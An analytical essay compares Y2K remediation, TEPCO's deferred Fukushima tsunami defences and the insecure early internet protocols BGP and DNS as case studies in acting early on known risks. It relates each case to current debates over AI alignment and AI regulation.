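In *The Millennium Bug* (1999), Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge University, recalls a British bank that was installing an American accounting package in 1986, with thousands of modifications to suit its own practices. Anderson's manager pointed out that the package used two-digit years and would begin to fail in 1999. The installation would take until 1990, and the bank would then have at most four years before it had to start removing the system. The manager's superiors answered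 that the board had approved the plan and would tolerate no opposition, and the manager resigned a few months later. The bank eventually spent a fortune on the repair, because it had to remove most of its modifications before it could install a corrected version of the package.

Organizations that delayed also lost knowledge, because programmers kept undocumented changes in their own files and then left for other jobs. Thomas addressed the heads of sixty computer departments in one large British group and found that none was confident they could rebuild the key systems without introducing errors.

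Companies kept raising their estimates of repair costs. By December 1998, AT&T had raised its estimate from $300 million to $900 million and McDonald's from $8 million to $30 million, though Xerox had raised its estimate only from $116 million to $135 million. These increases reflect more than the cost of delay, since a company cannot know what repairs will cost until it has listed its systems.

The price of repairing each line of code, however, fell. In 1996 the usual estimate for business mainframe software was $1 to $2 a line, and experts expected it to exceed $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead, automated tools cut the price to a few pennies, according to Thomas. An organisation that delayed repairs from 1986 to 1996 let its stock of faulty programs grow, but one that delayed from 1996 to 1998 could buy much better tools, if it still had time to use them.

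### How the repair went

A Y2K project normally began with an inventory of every system that might handle dates, and compiling it was often harder than the programming. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms, and the US Department of Defense did not know how many critical systems it had.

Engineers then chose a repair for each faulty system. The most thorough was to expand every year to four digits, but this meant changing programs, files and databases together, often across several companies that shared data. A cheaper method, called windowing, kept the two digits and added a rule for reading them, for example that 00 to 19 meant 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 meant 1920 to 1999. Windowing only postponed the problem, and two connected systems with different rules could misread each other's dates. Many companies replaced their old systems, though they tended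 to add new features, fall behind schedule and then cut testing short.

Engineers had the advantage of being able to test for date faults in advance by setting a system's clock forward. When Chrysler did this at a Michigan assembly plant in 1997, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. In 1998 a Swedish utility tried it on a reactor's computers, which failed to recognise the date and shut the reactor down. Other tests were reassuring. Kraft checked 832 factory controllers and found that only 83 used dates and about three of those had a fault.

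Governments became heavily involved only in the last two years. In February 1998 President Clinton created a council under John Koskinen to coordinate the work, and his administration said Y2K was probably "the single largest technology management challenge in history" (Michigan Public, 2024). The Senate set up its special committee that April. In October Congress limited the liability of companies that shared Y2K information in good faith, because fear of lawsuits had kept them quiet. In Britain, auditors had already told clients they would not approve their accounts without assurances about critical systems. The United Nations held a first meeting in December 1998 with delegates from about 120 countries, and Koskinen thought perhaps half of them did not know why they were there. More than 170 countries sent delegates to the second meeting, in June 1999, and nearly all of those countries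 had begun a serious national effort.

Preparations were still patchy in early 1999. Only about half of American electric utilities had finished their repairs by December 1998, and more than 90% of doctors' offices had not started. The Senate committee concluded that most organisations had begun too late and would have to limit repairs to what they needed to survive. Organisations therefore made contingency plans that included extra staff and manual procedures. On New Year's Eve, the Federal Emergency Management Agency had about 800 people at work, and emergency managers in all fifty states were on alert.

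### What it cost

The usual figures for Year 2000 spending are $100 billion in the United States, including $8.5 billion by the federal government, and up to $500 billion worldwide. The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), traces these figures to very different kinds of sources.

| What the estimate covers | Amount | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | $8.34 billion | Office of Management and Budget |
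| US government and business | about $100 billion | Commerce Department |
| US government and business | $134 billion | International Data Corporation, a market research firm |
| United States | $150–225 billion | Gartner Group, a technology research firm |
| World | $320 billion | International Data Corporation |
| World | $500 billion | a *Newsweek* journalist |

Organisations had no agreed method for estimating the cost of repairs, and many allowed a dollar for each line of code. The totals also include new equipment that companies would have bought within a few years anyway, so the repairs themselves cost less than the amount spent.

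Forecasts of embedded chip failures were far too high. In late 1998 and early 1999 analysts expected 2–3% of the chips to fail, but testing in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to 0.001%. A British government report had put the number of embedded systems worldwide at around 7 billion in 1996. On that count, the early forecast implied 140 to 210 million failures and the later one about 70,000. Much of the public alarm was about these chips, because owners could seldom repair them without replacing the equipment.

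### The case that the spending was justified

The Senate committee judged that the money was necessary. The evidence available in 1998 and early 1999 had convinced it that the threat was real and that the consequences of inaction were "too dire to justify a lesser effort". The committee was right to judge the spending by what people knew when they had to decide. The reassuring figure for embedded chips, for instance, came too late to save much money. But the committee had spent two years urging organisations to act, so it was partly judging its own work. It also did not compare the cost with the damage avoided.

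The committee's report lists hundreds of failures. A bank fault delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day, a military intelligence satellite system failed shortly after midnight Greenwich time, and 800 slot machines shut down in Delaware. Seven American nuclear plants had minor faults in systems unrelated to safety. The committee could not verify every incident or confirm that Y2K had caused each one, and it found that none had led to serious disruption.

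The faults that engineers caught beforehand are better evidence for the committee's view. Thomas reports that Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired, that the US Coast Guard found errors that would have made ships lose steering, and that a tenth of Visa's card terminals could not handle cards expiring after 1999. If the owners had waited for the missile or the steering to fail, they might have discovered the fault in an emergency.

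### The case that most of it was wasted

John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had doubted the danger before 2000, argued the opposing case in *The Y2K scare* (2005). He accepts that the repairs prevented some problems, but argues that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K achieved nothing. His main evidence is that those who did little avoided serious trouble. They included small firms and schools that had ignored the problem, and Italy, whose official Y2K body first met in February 1999. British and American advisers had warned travellers about the countries they considered unprepared.

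Quiggin also thinks the evidence was available in time. Many organisations begin their financial year before January, so their accounting systems had to process dates in 2000 during 1999. According to Archives of IT, experts therefore expected trouble from April 1999, but very little followed. Gartner had forecast that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody had reported a failure in a critical system by then, so Quiggin argues that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

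He would have repaired the few systems that had to run continuously and fixed the others only if they failed. Computers often go wrong, and organisations were long used to correcting a bill or going back to paper for a day. Where a breakdown would have been unacceptable, engineers had usually built in a backup, such as level-crossing gates that fall shut when the power fails.

The argument from 1999 has three weaknesses. First, accounting programs process next year's dates early, but a controller that reads only today's date would show no fault until midnight on 31 December. Second, most large companies had aimed to finish their repairs by the end of 1998, so those repairs may partly explain why few systems failed in 1999. Third, much of the money had already been spent. International Data Corporation put American spending at $34 billion in 1999, about a quarter of the $134 billion total,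 so evidence from that year could have saved at most that quarter.

### Why the unprepared did so well

Supporters of the repair say that late starters relied on work that others had paid for. The falling price of repairing code fits this explanation, and the Senate committee adds that latecomers used American diagnostic software and published lists of compliant products. Quiggin answers that relying on others' work does not fit the claim that engineers had to check vast numbers of individual devices, and asks why Australia did not rely on it too. His point about devices fails where thousands of owners had the same model, because one manufacturer's test could serve them all. His question about Australia is harder to answer. A medium-sized country could probably have saved money by starting later, but if every country had done so, there would have been no earlier work to use.

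Italy is also a weaker example than Quiggin suggests. According to figures Thomas quotes, Italy spent $2.5 billion in 1999, or $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. Some analysts believed that Denmark and the Netherlands had spent as much per head as the United States, so the effort was not confined to English-speaking countries. Italy's experience suggests that the United States could have spent less, but not that it could have done almost nothing.

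Software companies also sent out corrections worldwide, and The Conversation argues that this protected customers who had not prepared. The Senate committee's list allows a rough test, because it includes businesses that never installed the corrections. A small trucking firm in Portland could not open any of its accounts, and merchants who had skipped a free update to their payment software charged customers repeatedly for the same purchase. The corrections evidently mattered, but owners could repair most of these faults afterwards at modest cost.

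Some organisations had only set their clocks back, which left the fault in place but let them appear ready. The committee thought most of the fixes abroad were of this kind. Setting the clocks back did, however, give some owners an inexpensive way to gain time.

Many failures also went unreported. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, told the international Y2K centre that they had had no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many. Even before 2000, over 70% of companies in American surveys had experienced a Y2K fault without the public noticing. Quiggin argues that this supports fix on failure, because the approach suits faults that a company can repair before anyone notices.

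He is right about failures that the owner can see, but fix on failure works only if someone notices the failure, and in one serious British case nobody did for some time. A pathology system used by nine hospitals began miscalculating women's ages in January 2000, so laboratories gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Women at high risk were told that they needed no further testing. According to Thomas, the fault was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed that an unusually high number of babies had the condition.

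### What Anderson found at Cambridge

The best evidence on smaller organisations comes from a survey that Anderson described on 11 December 1999, before anyone knew the outcome. Anderson sat on the Y2K committee of Cambridge University, whose more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges ran hospital clinics, laboratories, kitchens, offices and survey flights. In July 1998 he told colleagues there was perhaps a 5% chance of serious national disruption, a 15% chance of significant local disruption, a 60% chance of indirect harm from business failures abroad, and a 20% chance of no measurable damage.

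Each department then listed its systems, identified the critical ones, and tested them or checked with the supplier. Most had no fault. Of those that did, the largest group only needed someone to reset the date by hand after the new year. Others, such as a heart recorder whose tapes doctors read at once, would print a wrong date that did not matter, and a few were home-made instruments that would inconvenience only their owners. Suppliers had provided corrections for all the major equipment, including the scanners. The university had to replace the few others, such as radiation counters, two door-entry systems and three burglar alarms.

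Anderson found nothing in this last group that would have caused a catastrophe if the university had ignored it until January. If an electronic door failed, someone could fit an ordinary lock in half an hour. The biggest worry was an old accounting system whose replacement was running late, but staff could run two copies of it side by side or write cheques by hand. Some of the reports were opportunistic, such as one department's request for a new microwave oven. He concluded that most of the effort had been wasted and that the average small business owner who had done nothing was "acting quite rationally".

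The survey supports Quiggin on small organisations, and its findings don't rely on hindsight. It is weaker evidence about large ones, because a bank or a power grid has to keep running, whereas a university can send its students home. Anderson still thought that a big company might collapse. The suppliers' corrections also complicate the finding. Cambridge needed to do little about its scanners because the manufacturers had done the work, probably for fear of lawsuits.

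### The preparedness paradox and the allocation of blame

The absence of disaster at the New Year did little to show whether the repairs had been necessary, because both the people who made them and the sceptics had expected it. Those who had repaired their systems credited the repairs, while the sceptics concluded that there had never been much to repair. This was an example of the preparedness paradox. Distinguishing between the two explanations required other evidence, such as tests with the clock set forward or the experience of firms that had not installed corrections.

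Few people checked whether the Y2K preparations were worth the money. Quiggin notes that Australia's official account of its programme, which cost an estimated A$12 billion, ran to 17 pages and did not weigh costs against benefits. Leon Kappelman, an American professor who had worked on the preparations, told Slate in 2009 that 80% to 90% of the money had been well spent, but this was a guess. Quiggin wrote in *Y2K*, twenty-five years after the event, that hardly anyone had changed their mind. According to The Conversation, people who reject climate science or vaccination often cite Y2K as proof that experts raise false alarms.

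The paradox also affects decisions made beforehand, because people can anticipate how others will judge them. Quiggin considers this a better explanation of the spending than lobbying by consultants. A manager who recommended full repair ran almost no risk, since the repair could be credited if nothing went wrong. One who recommended fix on failure would gain little personally from the money saved, but would be blamed for any breakdown, whether or not Y2K had caused it. In the United States, the company would probably also face a lawsuit, and jurors could easily understand both the fault and the warning.

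This is persuasive for 1998 and 1999, but earlier incentives had discouraged repair. In 1986 the manager at Anderson's bank suffered for urging it, and the directors who ignored him had little to fear, because the failure was thirteen years away and they might well have left by then. The same pressures can therefore lead people to neglect a distant danger and then overspend on it once it is close.

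Quiggin suggests appointing official sceptics, modelled on the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, and evaluating preventive programmes after they end. He doubts that either would have stopped the excess, although they might have moved some money from Y2K repairs to general disaster planning. For distant risks, the same reasoning would support giving someone the job of pressing for early repair.

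### Y2K in arguments about AI

Some writers on AI treat Y2K as a model to follow. *Y2K*, a forum post by a specialist in software maintenance, calls it "successful practice" for AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The post contrasts the international cooperation of 1999 with the response to COVID-19, and expresses the hope that governments will manage the race to build advanced AI more as they managed Y2K. The Y2K repair shows that thousands of organisations can finish a tedious preventive job by a deadline. It is weaker evidence that they would accept limits on something they want, because it did not require anyone to give up a useful product.

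Loeb instead draws a lesson from how the fault arose. Programmers adopted two-digit years to save money, the practice became a standard, and by the 1990s even people who never touched a computer depended on systems that used it. Companies are now building AI into banking, telecommunications and energy for similar reasons, and Loeb asks which of today's harmless-looking standards will cause trouble in thirty years. This comparison does not depend on whether the spending of the 1990s was justified, so Quiggin's criticism does not affect it.

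Others think the comparison is misleading. Bryan (2026), in *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K*, points out that Y2K had a deadline, whereas people always seem to place the danger from AI about five years away. That criticism has become less fair as some forecasters have moved their dates closer, but a shifting forecast is still very different from a fixed date. Bryan also notes that nobody wanted two-digit years to break banking software, while millions of people want AI to become more powerful.

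Programmers also knew how to repair the date fault. They had to find the dates, change them and test the result, and the only doubt was whether they would finish in time. Researchers have no comparable procedure for a model with the wrong goals. The date fault also did not adapt to the repairs, whereas an attacker or a competing company might. Commenters on the forum post add that owners could set the clock forward to see what would happen if they did nothing, and one thinks this was the deciding factor. No equivalent test can show how an AI system will behave once it has more power and less supervision.

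The comparison works better for hidden software defects. Dash (2026) applies the comparison to AI tools that find security flaws, which could force organisations everywhere to update their systems at once. Engineers can usually correct such a flaw once they know of it, as they could with a two-digit year. But in Dash's version, nobody knows which systems are affected or when the deadline is. Organisations therefore cannot schedule repairs as companies did in the 1990s, but they can still make an inventory of their systems, which many of those companies lacked.

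## The Fukushima seawall: a known hazard put off for further study

In 2008, engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 m at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast, which had defences for about 5.7 m. Unlike companies preparing for Y2K, TEPCO did not know when the failure would come and could not rehearse it by setting a clock forward. A senior manager asked for more study, which was still under way on 11 March 2011, when a tsunami of roughly the calculated height flooded the plant and three reactors melted down.

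### How the estimates grew

The government licensed the plant between 1966 and 1972 for a maximum tsunami of 3.1 m, the height a wave from the 1960 Chile earthquake had reached at a port 40 km to the south. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) notes in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) that the site was originally about 35 m above the sea. The builders dug it down to 10 m for Units 1 to 4.

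No rule required TEPCO to review the hazard later, but it did so several times. In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for assessing the hazard from historical records. Those records contained no large earthquake in the part of the Japan Trench off Fukushima, so the method assumed that none would happen there. But the same year, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion said such an earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench.

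TEPCO's engineers tested the second view by moving a model of an earthquake off Sanriku 200 km south, to the sea off Fukushima. Omoto (2016), in *Learnings from Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident*, reports that this produced a tsunami of 10 m, and up to 15.7 m when the engineers varied the details. They also tried a new reconstruction of the Jogan tsunami of the year 869.

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height | What TEPCO did |
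|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Chilean tsunami of 1960 | 3.1 m | Designed the plant for it |
| 2002 | Civil engineers' method | 5.7 m | Adopted it as the new assumed maximum |
| 2008 | Jogan tsunami | above 9 m | Took no protective measures |
| 2008 | Earthquake model moved from Sanriku | up to 15.7 m | Asked for a review of the method |
| 2009 | Civil engineers' method with new seabed data | 6.1 m | Raised the motors of some cooling pumps |

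Sakae Muto, then deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, learned of the highest result in June 2008 and approved a plan to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to review its guidelines. According to *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011), an account of a company press conference, the executive in charge of nuclear power also knew by June 2010, but the board did not discuss it. TEPCO gave the regulator some test results in 2009. Greenpeace's *Lessons from Fukushima* says that TEPCO warned the regulator of a possible wave above 10 m four days before the disaster. The regulator did not ask for protective work.

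### How the plant failed

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 14:46. Units 1 to 3 were running and shut down automatically, while Units 4 to 6 were already down for maintenance. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so it still has to be cooled. The shaking cut off the outside power supply, and emergency diesel generators started in all six units. Up to this point the plant had worked as designed.

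The first wave arrived about 40 minutes later, and the seawalls held it back. The second came ten minutes after that and reached 14 or 15 m. It wrecked the shoreline pumps that supplied cooling seawater to the plant, including most of its generators. The water around Units 1 to 4 was 1.5 to 5.5 m deep, according to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012). Water flooded the lower floors, which held generators, batteries and the switchgear that distributes their power. Units 1 to 5 lost all alternating current. Units 1, 2 and 4 also lost their batteries within about 15 minutes, so operators at Units 1 and 2 could not read essential instruments.

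Unit 1 had a backup cooler that needed no pump, but a safety circuit closed its valves when the power failed. The *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) from the government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations found that staff wrongly assumed the cooler was still working and so lost time finding another source of water.

Units 2 and 3 had pumps driven by the reactors' own steam, and Unit 3 still had batteries. At 2:42 on 13 March, Unit 3's operators switched off its last steam-driven pump because they doubted it was delivering enough water. They then could not lower the reactor's pressure enough for fire engines to pump water in until 9:25. The fuel melted in Units 1 to 3, hydrogen exploded in the buildings of Units 1, 3 and 4, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

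### Why Onagawa survived

Tohoku Electric Power Company's Onagawa plant was about 70 km from the epicentre, while Fukushima Daiichi was nearly 180 km away. The tsunami was more than 13 m high at both, according to the Taipei Times (2012). Onagawa had some flooding but shut down safely, and IAEA inspectors (2012) found its structures "remarkably undamaged".

The Taipei Times credits a seawall of nearly 14 m with protecting the Onagawa plant from the tsunami, while World Nuclear News, in *IAEA mission to visit Onagawa* (2012), credits the plant's elevated position. The height of the ground gave most of the protection. The builders had put the main buildings 14.8 m above the sea, and although the earthquake lowered the coast by about a metre, the site stayed just above the wave.

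*Onagawa a reason for trust* (2012), a letter in The Japan Times from a member of the IAEA's mission, traces the concern with safety at the Onagawa plant to 1968, when Yanosuke Hirai joined the plant's planning committee. Hirai, a former vice president of the company, knew of the Jogan tsunami and reportedly insisted on a height of 14.8 m when colleagues thought 12 m was enough.

Hirai had two advantages over TEPCO's managers in 2008. Nobody had built anything at Onagawa yet, so extra height was fairly cheap, whereas the ground level at Fukushima had been fixed at 10 m for forty years. The deeply indented coast around Onagawa also magnifies tsunamis and has a long record of large ones, which the Fukushima coast lacked. Onagawa is good evidence for a generous margin at the design stage, but weaker evidence about what to do with a finished plant.

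Luck also helped save TEPCO's other nearby plant, Fukushima Daini, which is only 12 km from Daiichi. TEPCO had prepared Daini for a wave of 5.2 m, similar to the one it had planned for at Daiichi. The tsunami was about 9 m high at Daini, compared with 13 m at Daiichi, because two peaks of the wave coincided more strongly at Daiichi. Daini's main buildings stood at 12 m and flooded only in part. If the peaks had coincided a little further south, the tsunami might have destroyed Daini, because TEPCO had underestimated the hazard there too.

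### A wall or watertight rooms

In 2008 TEPCO's staff reportedly estimated that a new seawall would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years. Even if Muto had ordered one at once, it would not have been ready by March 2011. It might also have failed, because the 2011 earthquake released about eleven times as much energy as the one in the calculation, and its wave came over the eastern side of the site as well as the south. Japan's Supreme Court relied on these differences in 2022 when it ruled that the state was not liable for failing to order protective work. The majority thought a wall built to the 2008 calculation would probably have let the sea in. One judge dissented, arguing that the regulator could also have required watertight buildings.

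Watertight rooms only have to keep water away from the equipment inside them, not off the whole site. Three of Daiichi's thirteen emergency generators were air-cooled, so they could run without the seawater pumps. The air-cooled generator at Unit 6 stood on higher ground and kept running, and its reactor stayed cool. The ones serving Units 2 and 4 also escaped the water, but they could not supply power because their switchgear was in a basement that flooded. Moving generators uphill would have achieved little by itself. TEPCO would also have had to keep the switchgear dry, along with the panels that carried power to pumps and instruments. That would have been more work than fitting a few doors, but far less than building a seawall.

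Keeping the batteries dry would not have been enough on its own. Unit 3's batteries stayed dry, but the reactor still melted down, although staff had about 35 hours to arrange another water supply. The Investigation Committee found that TEPCO had no procedure for using fire engines to cool a reactor and no manuals for restoring power after a total loss. Writing such plans and running some drills would have cost very little and made the extra hours much more useful.

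The Tokai Daini plant, further down the coast, had partly improved its defences before the tsunami. After the local government published a higher tsunami forecast in 2007, the operator raised the wall around the plant's seawater pumps from 4.9 m to 6.1 m. Workers finished the wall in September 2010 but had not sealed all the openings in it. Six months later, a wave of about 5.4 m came through the gaps and disabled one of the three pumps that cooled the emergency generators. The other two kept working, and the reactor shut down safely. The wave was much smaller than the one at Daiichi, but it would have gone over the old wall.

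### Was it reasonable to wait?

TEPCO had serious reasons to doubt the 15.7 m figure. Nobody had recorded an earthquake of that kind off Fukushima, and the engineers had applied a model of one from elsewhere. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion rated its confidence in its own forecast as fairly low. The reconstruction of the Jogan tsunami was unfinished. According to Omoto, a 2006 study had put the probability of a 10 m tsunami at about 1 in 100,000 a year. The calculation matched the real wave partly by accident, since it assumed a magnitude of 8.3 and the actual earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0, which Japanese seismologists had not considered credible there.

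Managers also had to deal with the danger of earthquake shaking, which had already struck another TEPCO plant. In 2007 an earthquake shook Kashiwazaki-Kariwa harder than its designers had allowed for. The regulator had already ordered every nuclear operator to recheck its plants against earthquakes. It now added new requirements, and survey equipment and specialist engineers ran short. The work made Daiichi safer. In 2011 the shaking there exceeded the design values without notable damage to safety equipment, and staff directed the emergency response from an earthquake-resistant building that had opened eight months earlier.

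These are good reasons not to have started a seawall in 2008, but weaker reasons for taking no other precautions. Cheap protection would have kept open the option of deciding on the wall later, just as waiting did.

The Headquarters put the chance of such an earthquake in any one section of the trench at about 6% in thirty years, or roughly 1 in 500 a year. If TEPCO had seen only a one-in-ten chance that this estimate was right for Fukushima and that the wave would also flood the plant, the risk would have been 1 in 5,000 a year, or about 0.055% over the 33 months from June 2008 to the disaster. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the accident at 21.5 trillion yen, so removing the risk for those 33 months would have been worth roughly 12 billion yen, or about 600 million yen if the 2006 study was right. Either sum would have paid for batteries, portable pumps and drills,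 and the larger sum would probably have paid for substantial waterproofing as well.

The seawall would have given no protection for four years, and then protection worth about 4 billion yen a year, at a plant whose oldest reactor was already 37 years old. It might have taken a decade or more to justify its cost. TEPCO did not have the 21.5 trillion yen figure in 2008, but after Chernobyl it had reason to expect that a meltdown would be expensive.

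Floods at other plants also supported making rooms watertight, whether or not the disputed earthquake model was right. A storm had flooded two reactors at Le Blayais in France in 1999, the Indian Ocean tsunami had flooded seawater pumps at Madras in 2004, and a broken pipe had flooded a reactor building at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2007. The Japanese parliament's independent commission, which called the accident "manmade" in its 2012 report, found that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. The Investigation Committee thought TEPCO should have acted despite the uncertainty, because the written record of tsunamis is short and a flood can disable many safety systems at once. The committee was writing with hindsight, but both reasons were available in 2008.

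Managers had other reasons to prefer further study. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) admits that staff believed announcing new risks would lead regulators and local communities to demand excessive measures, and perhaps long shutdowns. The Investigation Committee adds that people may take a safety improvement as an admission that the plant was unsafe before. By asking for a review, managers could respond to the calculation without admitting anything or closing a reactor. They also sent the question back to the body whose method had left out the disputed earthquake.

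Japanese courts have disagreed about the executives' responsibility. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, and held that watertight buildings could have prevented the disaster. An appeal court overturned the order in 2025 because it thought the executives did not have enough reason to foresee the tsunami. Criminal courts acquitted Muto and two others. Courts may reasonably require stronger evidence to punish someone than engineers require to seal a basement.

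### What a deadline would have changed

TEPCO did set a target date for its wider safety review, originally planning to finish the assessment of Daiichi by June 2009. The company then issued interim reports on earthquake shaking and left tsunamis for the final report. By December 2010 it was planning internally to submit its final reports between fiscal year 2011 and about 2015. Nothing changed at the plant when the June 2009 date passed, so TEPCO would probably have missed another date of the same kind.

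A deadline for the further study would have helped if missing it had led to protective work. In June 2008, TEPCO could have decided to protect the switchgear and batteries against a 15.7 m wave unless reviewers ruled it out within a year. Work could then have started in June 2009, 21 months before the tsunami. The earthquake-resistant building was finished about three years after the earthquake that prompted it, so a major reconstruction might not have been finished in time. Sealing rooms and moving some equipment would have been more feasible.

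Portable equipment takes even less time. On 30 March 2011 the regulator ordered Japan's nuclear operators to obtain mobile generators, pumps and hoses and to practise using them, and by early May it had confirmed that they had. Even a deadline at the end of 2010 would have left enough time for that. The regulator could have imposed one when TEPCO first brought it test results in 2009, but preparing for severe accidents was voluntary for operators in Japan.

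## Security left out of the early internet

TEPCO owned the Fukushima plant and could have protected it without asking other companies, but the internet has no single owner. More than 75,000 separate networks exchange data using common protocols, the rules that let different computers communicate. Changing a protocol does little until many of those networks adopt the change. Two of the protocols they all depend on had no way to check whether a message was true. The debate over regulating AI now includes the question of whether anyone could have prevented this at the start.

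### Routing that accepts any announcement

A network can receive data only if other networks have a route to it. Networks share these routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which the engineers Kirk Lougheed and Yakov Rekhter sketched on napkins over lunch in January 1989. A network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach. The neighbours add their own identifying numbers and pass the announcement on, until routers everywhere have a path to the block. If two announcements overlap, routers follow the one for the smaller block, because it is more specific.

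The original protocol does not check whether a network has any right to the addresses it announces. On 24 February 2008 Pakistan Telecom, which the government had ordered to block YouTube, announced a route for a range of 256 YouTube addresses. YouTube was announcing the same addresses as part of a range of 1,024. Pakistan Telecom meant the route only for its own customers, but its provider in Hong Kong passed it on. Routers around the world used the route for the smaller range instead of YouTube's, and most people could not reach YouTube for about two hours.

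### Name lookups without authentication

The Domain Name System (DNS), which dates from 1983, translates website names into numerical addresses. A user's computer sends a query to a server called a resolver, which queries the server responsible for that name and stores the answer for later. The resolver puts a number between 0 and 65,535 on each query and accepts the first reply that carries the same number and appears to come from the right server. An attacker who cannot see the query can still send forged replies with guessed numbers.

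This seemed hard to exploit, because an attacker who failed had to wait until the stored answer expired, often a day later. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found that an attacker could avoid the wait by asking for a series of made-up names within a domain, such as a bank's. Each name made the resolver send a new question, and each forged reply also gave a false address for the server in charge of the whole domain. If 100 forgeries arrived before each genuine reply, the attacker had an even chance of success after about 450 questions. Software makers quickly released a patch that made resolvers vary a second number, which raised the figure to about 30 million. A resolver still could not recognise a false answer if both numbers were right.

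In 2018 thieves used both weaknesses together. They announced addresses belonging to Amazon's name servers, answered lookups for the cryptocurrency site MyEtherWallet, and sent its users to a copy of the site. They stole about $150,000 from people who clicked past their browser's warning.

### The argument for early safeguards

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the internet's history as one of three main cases to support early safeguards for AI. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report after vetoing an AI safety bill, and it influenced later state legislation. According to the report, engineers designed the internet for a small, trusted community while experts were already warning about security. Policymakers responded to single incidents instead of requiring structural reform, and the flaws were entrenched by the time the network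 became commercial. The report concludes that governments should assess the risks of AI and build in protection while early design choices are still open.

The evidence cited from the 1970s is a 1976 article that reported 339 computer crimes, with an average loss of $544,000. The article attributed the crimes to the complexity and disorganisation of operating systems, the software that runs each computer. It therefore supports a warning about computer security in general, but not about the internet's protocols.

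Their main example is the worm that Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released in November 1988 to count the machines on the internet. It compromised 5–10% of them within a day. GAO, Congress's auditor, put the network at over 60,000 computers, so that would be roughly 3,000 to 6,000. The worm got in by exploiting faults in two common programs, guessing weak passwords, and using a feature that let users of one machine log in to another without a password. Morris had programmed it to copy itself one time in seven onto machines that already seemed infected, and the extra copies overloaded them.

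The worm spread through faulty programs and did not need false routes or false names. Timberg (2015) reports in *A Flaw In The Design*, a history for the *Washington Post*, that engineers wrote patches within days, and that one engineer who heard the news at a meeting said he thought he had already fixed the bug. Protocols that authenticated every machine would hardly have slowed the worm, because the infected machines were genuine. The reaction to the worm supports Bommasani and colleagues better than the worm itself does. The Pentagon funded a centre to coordinate responses to future attacks, but nobody required changes to the protocols. Jonathan Zittrain, later an adviser on the California report, wrote in a book for Yale University Press that most people found the attack "more a curiosity than a call to arms".

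### What the loss figure measures

Bommasani and colleagues write that the missed opportunity costs the United States "millions of dollars annually", and that consumers lose 0.9–4.1% of GDP each year. These figures are inconsistent, since 0.9% of GDP was $168 billion in 2016. The percentages come from Douglas Thomas's *Cybercrime Losses* (2020), a study for the US standards agency NIST. Thomas estimated losses to businesses, not consumers, and only for 2016.

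No recent survey was large enough, so Thomas scaled up one from 2005 that 8,079 of 36,000 businesses had answered. For the lower figure, Thomas assumed that the businesses that did not reply lost nothing, and for the higher one, that they lost as much on average as those that did. In 90% of Thomas's simulations, the loss was below 2.5% of GDP. Thomas thinks the estimates are probably low, because the digital economy more than doubled between 2005 and 2016. But the White House's Council of Economic Advisers put the cost of malicious cyber activity in 2016 at only $57–109 billion, or 0.31–0.58% of GDP according to Insurance Journal (2018).

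Neither estimate isolates the cost of insecure protocols. Thomas counted any crime against a company in which someone used a computer, including embezzlement, which an employee can commit on a secure network. Bommasani and colleagues also mention the theft of security clearance records from the federal government, but in that case the intruders logged in with a contractor's stolen credentials. To estimate the net cost of leaving security out, an economist would have to estimate the losses from crime that better protocols would have prevented, then subtract the money spent on those protocols and the losses from slower growth.

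### The objection that there was no opportunity

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, criticized this history in a March 2025 review of the draft report. The group places the supposed opportunity around 1975, when the Bell telephone monopoly was still in place and personal computers did not exist. The Internet Protocol would not be finalized for another six years, and its designers never meant their research project to become a public medium. The group argues that regulators would therefore have guessed wrong about most of the problems. It says telephone companies would have used the rules to protect their revenue, and authoritarian governments would have used them to keep out unwanted information.

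As evidence, the group cites Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a rival to the internet protocols that governments and telephone companies developed through official standards bodies. The US government told its agencies to buy OSI products from 1990 but gave up five years later, when the simpler internet protocols were already in wide use. The group argues that people can anticipate the effects of such a technology three or four years ahead at most, and should deal with problems as they arise.

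The group is right that Bommasani and colleagues made an error in saying researchers had identified the weaknesses behind the 1988 worm "decades earlier", since the network did not exist in 1968. But the group itself chose 1975 as the date of the opportunity. The California report gives no year for it, and engineers wrote the two weak protocols later, DNS in 1983 and BGP in 1989. The failure of OSI suggests that large official committees are bad at designing protocols, but a government can also impose a requirement on a network it pays for. The Pentagon did so on 1 January 1983, when it made every computer on the ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, switch to the new TCP/IP protocols.

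Bommasani and colleagues published their final version in June 2025, after receiving more than 60 comments. Some were favourable, and the civil liberties group CDT called the case studies "revealing". The final version still refers to the "missed opportunity" and to warnings "decades earlier". Its summary of the criticism includes complaints that AI companies behave better than tobacco and oil companies did, but not the objection that the opportunity never existed. The revisions put more emphasis on building safety into early designs, the opposite of what the Internet Governance Project wanted.

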